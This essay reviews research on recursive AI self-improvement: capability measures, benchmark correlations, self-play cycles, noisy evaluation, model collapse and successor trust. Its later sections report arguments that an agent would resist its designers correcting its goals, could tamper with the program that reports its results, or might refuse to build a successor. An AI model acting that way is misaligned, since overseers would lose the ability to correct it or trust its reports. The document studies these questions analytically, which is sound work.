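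*gain in capability = weighted average of ln(old cost ÷ new cost)*

If the cost of one task halves and the cost of another falls to an eighth, weighting the tasks equally gives the same gain as if both costs had fallen to a quarter. Burtsev presents this as a local measure, not a universal scale of intelligence. It works best for comparing similar systems, because a task that the older system could not do at all has no old cost to put into the formula.

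The goal of self-improvement gives a basis for choosing the weights, because an ability should count for more if improving it would speed up AI research more. But these weights change as the system develops. Once AI writes research code cheaply and well, further improvement in coding adds little, and the judgement to choose good experiments becomes more valuable. A change to a model that would be real progress in one development cycle could therefore be nearly worthless a few cycles later.

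### The same progress on different scales

An ordering shows which version is better, but not by how much. Suppose a chess program gains 400 Elo points in each cycle and keeps playing the same opponent, which was its equal at the start. Ignoring draws, its results look like this:

| Cycle | Elo lead | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
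| 2 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 3 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

As with the chess ratings discussed earlier, progress is linear when measured in Elo points and exponential when measured in odds, but it almost stops when measured by the chance of winning. Ord doubts there is a clear answer about which description is best.

Growth that is faster than exponential on one scale can be slower on another. The earlier sequence of 10, 100, 10,000 and 100 million grows faster than exponentially, but its base-10 logarithms are 1, 2, 4 and 8, which grow exponentially. The number of times those logarithms have doubled is 0, 1, 2 and 3, which is linear growth.

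Defining an intelligence explosion as years of progress in months does not completely avoid this problem. Suppose a score rose from 100 to 200 last year and then reached 400 in a month. That month contained one year of progress if the old trend was a doubling every year, but two years if it was 100 points a year. A longer record of the old pace would help settle which trend to use.

Singular growth depends much less on the scale. Ord calls two measures "similar" if, whenever one grows without limit, the other does too. A quantity and its logarithm are similar. In Solomonoff's model, for instance, the speed of computers becomes infinite after 48 months, and so does the number of times it has doubled. Growth is therefore singular on both of two similar measures or on neither, even if it is faster than exponential on only one.

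Two reasonable measures of the same improvement can differ so much that one goes to infinity while the other stays finite. Engineers often measure reliability by the average time between failures. If a system makes a mistake every ten hours on average, it has about a 90% chance of getting through an hour without one. At 100 hours between mistakes the chance is about 99%, and at 1,000 hours it is about 99.9%. If the time between failures went to infinity on some date, this chance would reach 100% on that date. Ord compares this to a false singularity in physics, which comes from the choice of coordinates and disappears when physicists choose better ones. A measure of AI progress could in principle really go to infinity even if the system had only stopped making mistakes on one kind of task.

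### What the two best-known measures capture

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, judged by how long skilled people take, that the model completes half of the time. The tasks are mostly software and other professional computer work. Ord considers the time horizon somewhat like a time between failures. An infinite horizon would mean that a model did this kind of work perfectly for any length of time, but the model might still be poor at learning from a few examples, continuing to learn after training or thinking creatively. The time horizon also doesn't measure how fast the model works, so it can rise without shortening the development cycle. METR's tasks take people at most 16 hours, and it does not use them to estimate longer horizons.

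The Epoch Capabilities Index instead combines many benchmarks, 41 according to Epoch AI, the research organisation that publishes it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes its method, which places model capability and benchmark difficulty on one scale. Few models have results on every benchmark, but overlapping results connect them. If one model has results on benchmarks A and B and another has results on B and C, their results on B help show how A compares with C.

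The units of the index are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. In theory, a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but other quantities need not grow linearly with the index. When Epoch AI launched it, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, a 20-point gain would mean a sixteenfold increase in the horizon, so linear growth in the index would correspond to exponential growth in the horizon.

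Cunningham and colleagues use a third way to convert the index into a measure of capability, raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of the index. On this scale, GPT-5 is about 485 million times as capable as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This absurd-sounding figure doesn't affect their condition for accelerating efficiency, because the scale of capability cancels out. If they squared their measure, a 1% gain in efficiency would raise it by twice as many percent, but each percent would speed up research by only half as much, so the product, which is the strength of the core feedback loop, would stay the same. Efficiency has a natural unit, since it comes from the amount of compute needed for a given result. The scale problem therefore matters much less for whether AI research would accelerate than for whether intelligence would.

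Neither measure is enough to establish whether gains are general. METR's horizon covers a fairly narrow range of work. The Epoch index covers more but reduces the results to one number. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score even if it is very capable in its field, so a model built only for AI research could be much more important to the loop than its score suggests. Companies can also train models to do well on particular benchmarks, which would make their scores too high. Epoch AI publishes separate versions of the index for mathematics and software engineering, which can show some differences that the overall number hides.

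### Narrow and broad abilities

Cunningham and colleagues replace the single measure of capability with two. Narrow ability helps to improve algorithms, and broad ability affects the rest of the economy. The feedback loop runs only through narrow ability, so broad ability accelerates only under an extra condition:

*strength of the feedback loops + change in pass-through > 1*

The strength of the loops is the total from the earlier rule for adding loops, calculated using narrow ability. Pass-through is the percentage by which broad ability rises when efficiency rises by 1%. The extra term, called a superelasticity, is the percentage by which pass-through changes when efficiency rises by 1%.

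Suppose the loops add up to 1.2, so that efficiency accelerates, but pass-through falls by 0.3% for each 1% gain in efficiency, which brings the total down to 0.9. By the time efficiency has risen sixteenfold, it is growing 74% faster than at the start, but broad ability is growing 24% more slowly. People outside the AI companies could see progress slow while research inside the companies sped up.

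This could happen to a system that became excellent at tasks with checkable answers and stalled on everything else. Ord notes that much recent progress has come from training models on tasks where a program can check the result, and he suggests that performance may level off where no such check exists. If this conjecture is right, even unlimited efficiency would not make AI better than people at every intellectual task.

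The self-improvement loop itself could also stall, because parts of AI research are hard to check. It may take a full training run to find out whether a promising result from a small trial was just luck, and years to find out whether a line of research was worth pursuing. If AI never became good at these judgements, people would remain a bottleneck. Such a system would pass the test for narrow ability only if the checkable parts of research were enough to keep the loop going.

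Cunningham and colleagues admit their clean division is a strong simplification. They think a narrow acceleration could also cover much of mathematics and programming, where answers are easier to check, and could eventually spread to other work. They guess that the extra term is close to zero for AI capability as a whole, because capability has followed a steady relationship with compute over many orders of magnitude. But they rely on the Epoch index for this, and every benchmark in it needs a rule for scoring answers, so the steady trend is weak evidence about work that nobody knows how to score.

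### Do abilities rise together?

The choice of weights would matter little if models that were better at one thing were usually better at everything. Benchmark scores give some support for this. Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models, using a measure that is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs of different kinds.

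Researchers also use factor analysis and related methods to look for a few hidden quantities that could explain many scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation in the scores of 156 language models on ten benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found 79% for 96 model configurations and twelve benchmarks. An earlier study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac found about 66%, according to Kearns (2026) in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*.

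Part of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. A model from 2025 beats one from 2020 on almost any test, even if the company had to improve each ability separately. Zhu tried to correct for this by removing the part of each score that release date could predict. The main factor then accounted for 59.6% of the variation the benchmarks had in common, down from 74.5%, but the true change could have been anything from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall.

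In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) made a similar correction for 19 models and five benchmarks, and the main factor's share fell from 90% to 77%. He also compared models from different periods on four benchmarks. The share was 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% for those released after September 2024, when companies began to release models that reason at length before they answer. This might mean that abilities were becoming less closely correlated, but the last group contained only four models, and Krakauer says he cannot confirm the change statistically.

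He then subtracted the common factor and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He reads this as specialisation underneath a general ability. The average is poor evidence for that, because the subtraction would produce a similar figure even without specialisation. The five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the common factor, so the remainders of each model's scores must add up to nearly zero. If those remainders vary by similar amounts, their average correlation will be about −0.25. The groupings are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated positively with hard science questions, and school arithmetic with writing code.

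Zhu found another sign that one number doesn't fully describe a model's abilities. He hid one benchmark at a time and predicted the models' scores on it from the other eleven. For four benchmarks that imitate paid work, a simple average of the others explained 77% of the differences between models, and a set of three factors explained 81%. This small gain disappeared when he used methods based on decision trees, although those methods were less accurate overall.

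### Does practice on one kind of task help with others?

A common factor in benchmark scores does not show why abilities rise together, because the scores would look much the same under two different explanations. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes both as possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and companies work on all of them at once.

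In the deep world, a self-improving system that practised on checkable mathematics and code would also improve the judgement it needs to choose experiments. In the contingent world it might not, and the company would then have to train that judgement some other way.

Epoch AI found one main component that captured about half of the variation in its benchmark data, and a weaker second one that was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on the second were good at long tasks with tools but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest scorers were all versions of Claude. This fits Anthropic's focus on coding, and Epoch AI treats it as slight evidence that work on one ability does not automatically improve the others. It finds stronger evidence in the large sums that companies spend on practice tasks for particular industries. Even this is not decisive, since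 specialised tasks might still produce general improvements.

Correlations across finished models are a poor test of transfer, because companies train each model on many kinds of task. A better test would start with two copies of the same model, give only one extra practice on checkable problems, and compare the two on work that experts have to judge. Epoch AI suggests that outsiders could test transfer by finding an unusual benchmark and seeing whether scores on it follow general capability. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual.

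Even in the contingent world, Epoch AI expects that companies could keep improving many abilities at once, as long as they can afford the data and compute for each. Self-improvement could continue, but with less help from transfer. Automated researchers would have to produce useful training for every ability their own work required, including those where they couldn't reliably check the answers.

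## Could successive changes cancel out, go in circles or make the system worse?

In most of the growth models described so far, capability can't rise for a while and then fall. The growth rate in these models depends only on the current level of capability:

*rate of change of A = f(A)*

Suppose A is rising as it passes 100. To end up lower later, it would have to come back down through 100. But the equation gives the same positive growth rate at 100 every time, so A can never reverse. In a footnote, Ord calls this an artefact of the simple setup. He adds that capability could dip for a while before taking off if its growth also depended on the date, or if the equation described how the growth rate itself changes. The simpler models rule out reversals by construction, so they can't be evidence that self-improvement would keep to one direction.

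A reversal needs something extra, which could be a delay before changes take effect, progress in separate steps, an outside shock such as a loss of compute, or a second variable such as the growing complexity of the software. These make a reversal possible but don't guarantee one. Burtsev's model has a delay, for example, but its growth rate is a product of positive numbers, so capability never falls. This is also why AI keeps everything it has gained when momentum ends in his simulations.

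### Correcting too much

Progress in separate steps can reverse when each correction is too large. Suppose x is some setting of an AI system, with a best value of 1, and each development cycle changes it by this rule:

*next x = x + 2.2 × x × (1 − x)*

The rule raises x when x is below 1 and lowers it when x is above 1. If the same correction acted continuously, x would rise smoothly to 1 and stay there. The table shows what happens when the correction is applied in steps, with a multiplier of 2.2 and with a multiplier of 1.

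| Cycle | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier of 2.2 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.76 | 1.16 | 0.75 | 1.16 | 0.75 |
| Multiplier of 1 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

With the larger multiplier, x ends up alternating between about 0.75 and 1.16. At 1.16 it is 0.16 too high, but the next correction lowers it by 0.41. With the smaller multiplier, x improves more slowly at first but then reaches the best value, 1.

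In AI development, x might be how sceptical a model is about its own experiments. A model that is too trusting reports lucky results as discoveries. The company responds by training the successor on many examples of results that failed to hold up, and the successor rejects good ideas along with bad ones. The company then makes the next version less sceptical. It can't stop a correction halfway, because it sees the effect only after training and testing a new model. The sixth version is no better than the second, even though each one fixes the most obvious fault of the one before.

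A simple alternation like this is easy to notice and fix. The midpoint between 0.75 and 1.16 is about 0.95, which is close to the best value. The problem would be harder to fix if the company were adjusting hundreds of settings at once and each correction disturbed the others.

### Beating the last version

A process can also go in circles even when every version beats the one before it. Suppose a program learns rock-paper-scissors by playing against its own latest version. If it starts by always playing rock, it learns to play paper, then scissors to beat paper, and then rock to beat scissors, so after three successful updates it is back where it started.

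Self-play, or training a program against itself, has worked very well in chess and Go. But Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that it relies on the assumption that a version that beats the last one also beats all the earlier ones. They prove that any game of the kind they study is the sum of two parts. In the transitive part, each player has a rating and the higher rating wins. In the cyclic part, a player's wins against some opponents always balance its losses against others.

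In the disc game, a purely cyclic example, each player has a position on a clock face. It beats anyone up to six hours behind it and loses to anyone up to six hours ahead. If each new version of a player is the best reply to the last, a player that starts at 12 moves to 3, then 6, then 9, and then back to 12. Each version beats its predecessor by the largest possible margin, but its average result against all players stays at zero.

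A system that learns in small steps can still go in circles. *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization* (2020) tests a standard learning method on matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. The best strategy is to play heads half of the time, but the players' probabilities of playing heads kept circling around one half without settling.

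Most games that people enjoy lie somewhere between chess ratings and rock-paper-scissors. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) compares them to a spinning top. Height stands for skill, and width stands for how many styles beat one another in circles at that level. The top is widest in the middle and narrow at the tip, where skill matters more than style.

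Go provably contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, in which each strategy beats the one before it and the first beats the last. The proof uses players that spend their early moves sending each other a code number, then win or lose according to a prearranged list. Nobody trying to win would play this way, so the proof shows that long cycles exist but not that a learning program would get caught in one.

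The usual remedy is to train each new version against a population of earlier ones. Czarnecki and colleagues tested this with about 1,000 computer players per game. They started with a few of the weakest, then repeatedly replaced the oldest member with the weakest available player that could beat the population on average. Small populations went in circles. Larger ones reached a higher level before circling, and above a critical size training reached the best strategies in almost every experiment. In the disc game, no population was large enough to stop the cycling. For chess, *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found that a population of 50 was enough.

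AI research has no opponent to beat, but choosing between versions can create the same kind of circle. Here are three invented versions of a model:

| Version | Coding | Mathematics | Judging experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| Second | 70 | 80 | 60 |
| Third | 80 | 60 | 70 |

The second version beats the first on two of the three tests, the third beats the second on two, and the first beats the third on two. A company that kept whichever version won more tests could cycle through the three forever, even though each averages 70. Judging every version by the same weighted total would prevent this.

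However, the best weights change as a system develops (see the previous section). Suppose the company always picks the version that is strongest where its current model is weakest. It would replace the first version with the third to improve coding, the third with the second to improve mathematics, and the second with the first to improve judgement.

A version that scored 90 on all three tests would break the circle, so circling is mainly a danger when gains are small and reduce other abilities. Benchmark scores have tended to rise together, which suggests that recent models have not simply been going in circles, but this might not remain true once the large gains ran out.

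### Keeping the wrong changes

Progress also depends on telling good changes from bad ones. Suppose the true effects of proposed changes follow a normal distribution with a mean of −1 point and a standard deviation of 1, so only about one change in six would help. The company measures each change's effect with random error and keeps every change whose measured effect is above zero.

| Standard deviation of the measurement error | Changes kept out of 100 | Average true effect of a kept change | Total effect |
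|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | +0.53 | +8 |
| 0.5 | 19 | +0.29 | +5 |
| 1 | 24 | −0.08 | −2 |
| 3 | 38 | −0.68 | −26 |

The average kept change helps when the error is 0.5 but does harm when the error is 3. At the larger error, the company also keeps twice as many changes. Those changes look very good, measuring about 2.2 points above zero on average, so the company would record repeated successes while its model got steadily worse.

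If the errors are independent, averaging 36 tests of each change would reduce the error from 3 points to 0.5. Raising the threshold for accepting a change is a poor substitute for repeated testing. With an error of 3 points, the company would have to reject every change that measured below about 8 points just to break even, and only about one proposal in 500 would pass.

An evaluator can also become inadequate without losing accuracy. If the easy improvements run out and the average value of a proposed change falls from −1 to −2, an error of 0.5 is enough to make the kept changes slightly harmful on average. Rising difficulty can therefore make the system worse as well as slow its improvement.

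The example assumes that the company never checks the combined result. If it compared its current model with the one from 100 proposals earlier, a loss of 26 points would be obvious even with a measurement error of 3 points. Random errors are most dangerous when a company tests each change separately and relies on the sum of the measured gains.

Systematic errors are harder to catch. If a test gives longer answers higher marks, repeating it 36 times repeats the mistake. A model that judges its own work may also miss the errors it tends to make. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) cites a 2024 finding by Huang and colleagues that language models without outside feedback could not correct their own reasoning errors and often did worse after revising their answers. Models have improved a great deal since then, so this is weak evidence about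 how often the problem occurs now, but a better model can still miss its own mistakes when it evaluates itself.

### Learning from the previous model's output

In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann considered whether a machine could build another at least as complex as itself. As Zhang and colleagues recount, he thought that each machine below some critical size would build a simpler one, but that above that size complexity could grow from one machine to the next.

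Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, describe how AI models can degenerate when they learn from the output of earlier models, which they call model collapse. The models gradually lose information about the original data, starting with rare cases. Later their output becomes less and less varied, until it bears little resemblance to the original data.

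Chance alone can cause this. Suppose one example in 1,000 contains a certain pattern. If a model generates 1,000 examples for its successor, there is a 37% chance that none contains the pattern, and a successor that learns only from those examples can't recover it. In the simplest case, each model exactly copies the frequencies in its training examples. Eventually only one pattern remains, and a pattern that began as 1% of the data has a 99% chance of disappearing.

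A model may also be too simple to represent the data, or its training may introduce errors. *ForTIFAI* (2025) adds that the usual ways of generating text favour likely sequences, so even a perfect model would produce too many common examples and too few rare ones.

Shumailov and colleagues tested the process on a small language model with 125 million parameters, training each generation on text written by the one before. When they kept none of the original data, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 20 to 28. When they kept 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly. The models did not become useless in either case within the few generations tested.

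Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that the earlier studies were unrealistic in discarding the old data after each round. They compared this with keeping the original data and adding each generation's output to it. In a simplified mathematical model, whether the old data is kept determines whether the error has a limit. The table compares the error after many rounds with the error after one.

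| Training data in each round | After 10 rounds | After 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Only the latest model's output | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| Only the latest model's output, but more of it each round | 2.9 times | 7.5 times |
| The original data and all output so far | 1.5 times | 1.6 times |

If the company keeps everything, the *n*th round adds an error proportional to 1/*n*², and the total never exceeds about 1.64 times the first error. In the second row, the *n*th round adds an error proportional to 1/*n*, and the total grows slowly but without limit.

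Results were similar when Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained small language models on simple children's stories. Replacing the stories in each round made the models worse, but adding new stories to the originals did not. Keeping a fixed set of good examples was enough to protect the models, even though GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, rather than people, had written those examples.

The protection wasn't complete for images of faces. Even when the models kept all the data, their error rose slowly, and they stopped producing details such as glasses. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) likewise reports that several studies found accumulated data prevents complete collapse, while other work found that feedback loops disproportionately damage the representation of minority groups. Averages can hide such losses, which might matter a great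 deal in research because the most useful idea may be an unusual one.

Researchers still disagree about how much training on generated data harms a model. According to the later analyses described in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), severe collapse depends on strong assumptions, and the effect may be weaker in realistic training. But Zhang and colleagues cite a result by Dohmatob and colleagues that even a tiny share of generated data can stop larger training sets from improving a model. Both could be right, because Gerstgrasser and colleagues count collapse as avoided if the error stays below some limit, and a model that meets this standard may still have stopped improving.

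*Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* gives a more hopeful theoretical result, predicting that successive learners can settle on a well-structured set of data instead of degrading it. Its authors caution that they would need to extend the theory beyond deep linear networks, which are very simple.

A self-improvement loop has to do more than avoid collapse. Keeping the original data stops a model from forgetting what that data contained, but new information has to come from experiments, people or reliable checks. If a company generates a million solutions to mathematical problems and keeps only the ones that pass a proof checker, its next model trains on better data than the last model's unfiltered output. Model collapse is therefore a weak objection to self-improvement on checkable problems and a stronger one where nobody can reliably filter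 the output.

### How could a process keep its direction?

The simplest safeguard is to keep the best version so far and return to it whenever a new one is worse. If the comparisons were always right, ability could never fall. But when tests are noisy, the version with the highest score may just have been lucky. Suppose a company tests 100 equally good versions with an error of 3 points. The highest score will be about 7.5 points too high on average, so a new version that is actually 3 points better has only about a 7% chance of beating it. The company can avoid this by retesting the old version alongside each new one, but it has to pay for the extra tests. Because the rule rejects anything worse than the current best, the company may also miss improvements that require ability to fall temporarily.

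An archive of many versions solves part of that problem, because the company can continue from a version that isn't currently the best and can test new versions against a varied population. Balduzzi and colleagues compared self-play with three population methods in two games about dividing limited resources, and found some evidence that old versions are valuable. Self-play did worst when they counted only its final version. When they counted every version it had produced, it slightly outperformed two of the other methods in one game but still came last in the other.

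The number of pairs to compare in an archive grows roughly with the square of the number of versions. Ten versions need 45 comparisons, and 1,000 need almost half a million. Much of the compute also goes to branches that never lead to a better version. Some language-model systems that rewrite their own code already use archives, but they depend on outside benchmarks to choose between versions.

Outside tests can catch mistakes that a model and its own evaluator share. They might include problems the model has never seen, experiments by a separate team, or a full training run to confirm a result from small trials. Each of these takes time, people or compute. Companies also have to replace the problems regularly, because a test loses its value once developers start choosing changes to score well on it.

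More testing can add to momentum even when it makes each cycle much longer, but only if it improves the results enough to make up for the delay. Burtsev's limit on acceleration is ln(R)/τ, where R is the reproduction number and τ is the delay. Suppose quick tests give an R of 1.2 and a delay of three months, which puts the limit at about 6.1% a month. If careful tests doubled the delay to six months but raised R to 1.5 by letting more good ideas through, the limit would rise to about 6.8%. If R rose only to 1.4, the limit would fall to about 5.6%.

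The strictest safeguard is to require a proof that each change will help. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a program called the Gödel machine, which can rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the change would be beneficial. The same rule applies to changes to the code that searches for proofs. If the assumptions behind the proofs are correct, a lucky test result can't lead the machine to adopt a change that doesn't help.

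A machine that accepts only changes it can prove are improvements may also hardly ever change. Zhang and colleagues prove that whether a change is an improvement is, in general, undecidable, meaning that no single procedure can give the right answer in every case. For example, a change might make the machine run some other program to the end and then work twice as fast. The change helps only if the other program eventually stops, and Alan Turing showed that no method can determine this for every program. The machine would have to pass up any improvement it couldn't prove, however good it was.

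A machine could still prove that particular changes are improvements, for example that a new method of multiplying matrices always gives the right answer in fewer steps. But for most changes to how a language model learns, such as a new mix of training data, no theory lets anyone prove that the resulting model would be a better researcher. A proof also shows only that a change serves the goal written into the machine, so it doesn't protect against a goal that people chose badly.

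Zhang and colleagues report that practical self-improving systems have replaced the requirement for proof with statistical tests. These systems can try far more changes than a Gödel machine could, but they can also keep harmful ones by mistake.

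## Would the system's goals stay the same from one version to the next?

An AI system could become a better researcher with every version while its goals changed. Suppose a company builds an AI to find treatments for a disease. The second version works twice as fast, but its training rewarded treatments that looked good in early trials, so it looks for those instead of ones that work. The third is faster still and even better at producing impressive trial results. Goals could also stay the same without capability improving, if all three versions looked for treatments that work but the later ones were no better at finding them.

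The orthogonality thesis is the idea that any level of capability can go with any goal. *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of a serial killer who becomes more intelligent and disciplined without necessarily becoming kinder. "Alignment" is the work of giving an AI the goals its makers intend.

Goals can also affect whether the system keeps gaining speed. A successor with different goals might not pursue AI research, which is one of Chalmers's defeaters. An AI that wanted to protect its goals might refuse to build a successor.

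### Why an agent might protect its goals

In 2008 the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system will try to preserve its goals, and Bostrom made a similar argument in *Superintelligence*. In plain words, it goes like this:

1. The agent has a goal and does whatever it expects to serve that goal best.
2. It can foresee that its later versions will act on whatever goal it gives them.
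3. Later versions will usually do more for its present goal if they share that goal.
4. It judges a change by its present goal, not by the goal it would have afterwards.
5. So it will usually leave its goal alone.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes this mathematically and shows how much depends on lines 2 and 4. It describes an AI that plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it replace its goal with one that is always fully satisfied. In the invented example below, the AI expects to win 60 of its next 100 games if it ignores the bug. If it uses the bug, it will stop caring about its moves and win only five.

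| Type of agent | How it judges the change | Value of ignoring the bug | Value of using the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the goal it would have afterwards | 60 | 100 |
| Ignorant | By its present goal, without foreseeing that it would play differently | 60 | 60 |
| Realistic | By its present goal, foreseeing that it would play differently | 60 | 5 |

The hedonistic agent uses the bug. The ignorant agent has no preference, so it might change its goal or damage its own circuits by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to leave its goal alone. Hibbard had already proved a similar result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) for an agent that modifies itself only if it expects a definite gain. Everitt and colleagues showed that a realistic agent makes only harmless changes even when it chooses arbitrarily between equally good options.

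The proof assumes that the agent knows how each change will affect its behaviour, but nobody knows this for most changes to a language model's training. The proof also applies to bad goals, so a realistic agent would resist its designers' attempts to correct a mistake in its goal. An agent meant to keep learning what people value might have a reason to stop. The proof covers only changes to the goal itself, so the chess AI could keep its goal and tamper with the program that reports its wins.

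### When the argument doesn't apply

Real AI systems may not have a clear goal to protect. Drexler points out in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that the rational agent with a fixed goal began as an idealized model of human decision makers. A language model may argue for a policy in one conversation and against it in the next because two users asked it to. If no stable goal lies behind both answers, the model's behaviour could drift from version to version without the model resisting.

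A goal can also become unclear when an agent learns more about the world. Suppose an AI wants to keep as many people alive as possible and then discovers how to copy a human mind onto a computer. Its goal doesn't settle whether the copies are people, so two successors could inherit the same goal and interpret it differently.

The most important exception at present is that people design the successor. A company's staff choose how to train the next model, so the current model's goals matter only if it can influence that choice or secretly alter the work it does for the staff. Otherwise, whether the goals stay the same depends on what the company wants and how well its training methods work.

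### The problem of trusting a successor

An agent that designs its own successor can't predict everything the successor will do. If it could, the successor would hardly be more intelligent. The agent therefore has to trust the successor for more general reasons, such as knowing how the successor makes decisions. Researchers say that a property "tiles", like a pattern repeated across a floor, if agents that have it are not motivated to change it over time.

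In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied a case where an agent should find it easy to trust its successor. The agent acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, and it wants to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system of logic. The agent can check that the successor will take only actions the successor has proved safe. But to conclude that those actions are safe, the agent also has to accept that whatever its own system of logic proves is true.

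A theorem by the mathematician Martin Löb shows why a system of logic can't trust all its own proofs. Suppose a system, T, does trust them. Take a sentence, L, that refers to itself: "If T can prove L, then the red button is safe."

1. Suppose T can prove L. T can check this proof, so it can also prove that L is provable. From these two facts it can prove that the button is safe.
2. T can follow the reasoning in step 1. It therefore knows that if L is provable, "the button is safe" is provable too.
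3. Because T trusts its own proofs, it concludes that if L is provable, the button is safe.
4. This is exactly what L says, so T has proved L.
5. L is therefore provable, and by step 3 the button is safe.

None of these steps uses any information about the button, so T could use the same steps to prove that the button is dangerous, or that 1 equals 2. The Löbian obstacle is that a system which trusts all its own proofs can prove anything, which makes its proofs worthless.

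A stronger system of logic can prove that a weaker one is reliable, so the agent could give its successor a slightly weaker system. But an agent at level 10 could then have at most ten generations of successors, each able to prove less than the one before. Starting at an infinitely high level doesn't remove the limit, because any descending chain of this kind ends after finitely many steps.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two partial solutions. The first uses an endless series of systems, each of which trusts the next as long as a certain condition holds. A system can check the condition for any particular step but can't prove that it holds for every step, which avoids the contradiction. But in their example, the agent comes to believe that the usual axioms of set theory contradict each other. In the second, the agent trusts its successors for an unspecified number of steps, k. If a successor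 proves that an action is safe for k steps, its maker can conclude only that the action is safe for k−1. An outside observer can see that k could be as large as necessary, but it isn't clear what k would mean to the agent.

The researcher Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. That removes the obstacle but doesn't show that such agents would trust their successors. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport sketch proofs for agents that follow updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to do whatever it would have wanted to commit to in advance. In one version of the theory, the agent chooses a plan for every situation at once, so it has no reason to modify itself if results depend only on its outward behaviour. But this agent never has to trust a later decision, because it makes all its decisions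 at the start.

A more realistic agent makes one decision at a time, and it may fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button on two occasions and can't remember on the second what it did on the first. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. On each occasion, it will press red if it expects to press red on the other. Demski and colleagues can prove that such an agent trusts itself if they assume that it never faces a situation like this, but they call that assumption "bold and unjustifiable" and look for narrower ones.

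The Löbian obstacle makes it hard for an AI to be certain that its successor is safe, but the AI could still build one without proof, as AI companies do with new models. The small risks then add up over many versions. Suppose each new version has a 99% chance of keeping the previous version's goals, and lost goals never return. The original goals then have an 82% chance of surviving 20 versions, but only a 37% chance of surviving 100. For a 90% chance over 100 versions, each step would have to be about 99.9% reliable.

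### Would an AI refuse to build its successor?

An AI that can't be confident its successor will share its goals may have a reason not to build one. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the law professor Peter Salib (2024) argues that a more capable AI threatens the AI that made it for the same reasons it threatens people, since it might have different goals and be powerful enough to achieve them. He uses words like "want" and "fear" as metaphors, because the argument needs only an AI that acts as if it had goals. If he is right, self-improvement could stop even when the next improvement is technically possible.

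An AI might try to solve the problem by giving its successor the same training objective. Salib replies that a system can learn to pursue something different from what its training rewards. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which required a key. During training, there were always more chests than keys. When the researchers later gave the AI twice as many keys as chests, it collected every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were worthless. Similarly, an AI rewarded for making paper clips might come to value bending metal. If it trained a successor with the same rewards, the successor might discover that casting paper clips is more efficient and come to value casting instead. The two AIs would then compete for the same metal.

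Salib's prediction depends on the order in which AI acquires three abilities. He expects it to recognize the risk first, then learn to improve itself, and only later learn to align its successors. His evidence is that most people can understand the risk, very few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. On this view, AI progress would pause at roughly the human level, at least if AI systems could influence the decision. If AI learned to align its successors before it could build them, it would have no reason to pause. Salib answers that alignment would then be easier than he thinks, which would also be good for people.

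Perhaps AI systems will improve one another without recognizing any risk. Salib thinks this is unlikely for an AI that improves itself deliberately, because it would have to understand its own goals to know what counts as an improvement. But in a footnote he makes a large exception for people who build better AI using AI tools that lack this awareness. Even if the tools understand their situation, the people who run the AI company still decide whether to train the next model.

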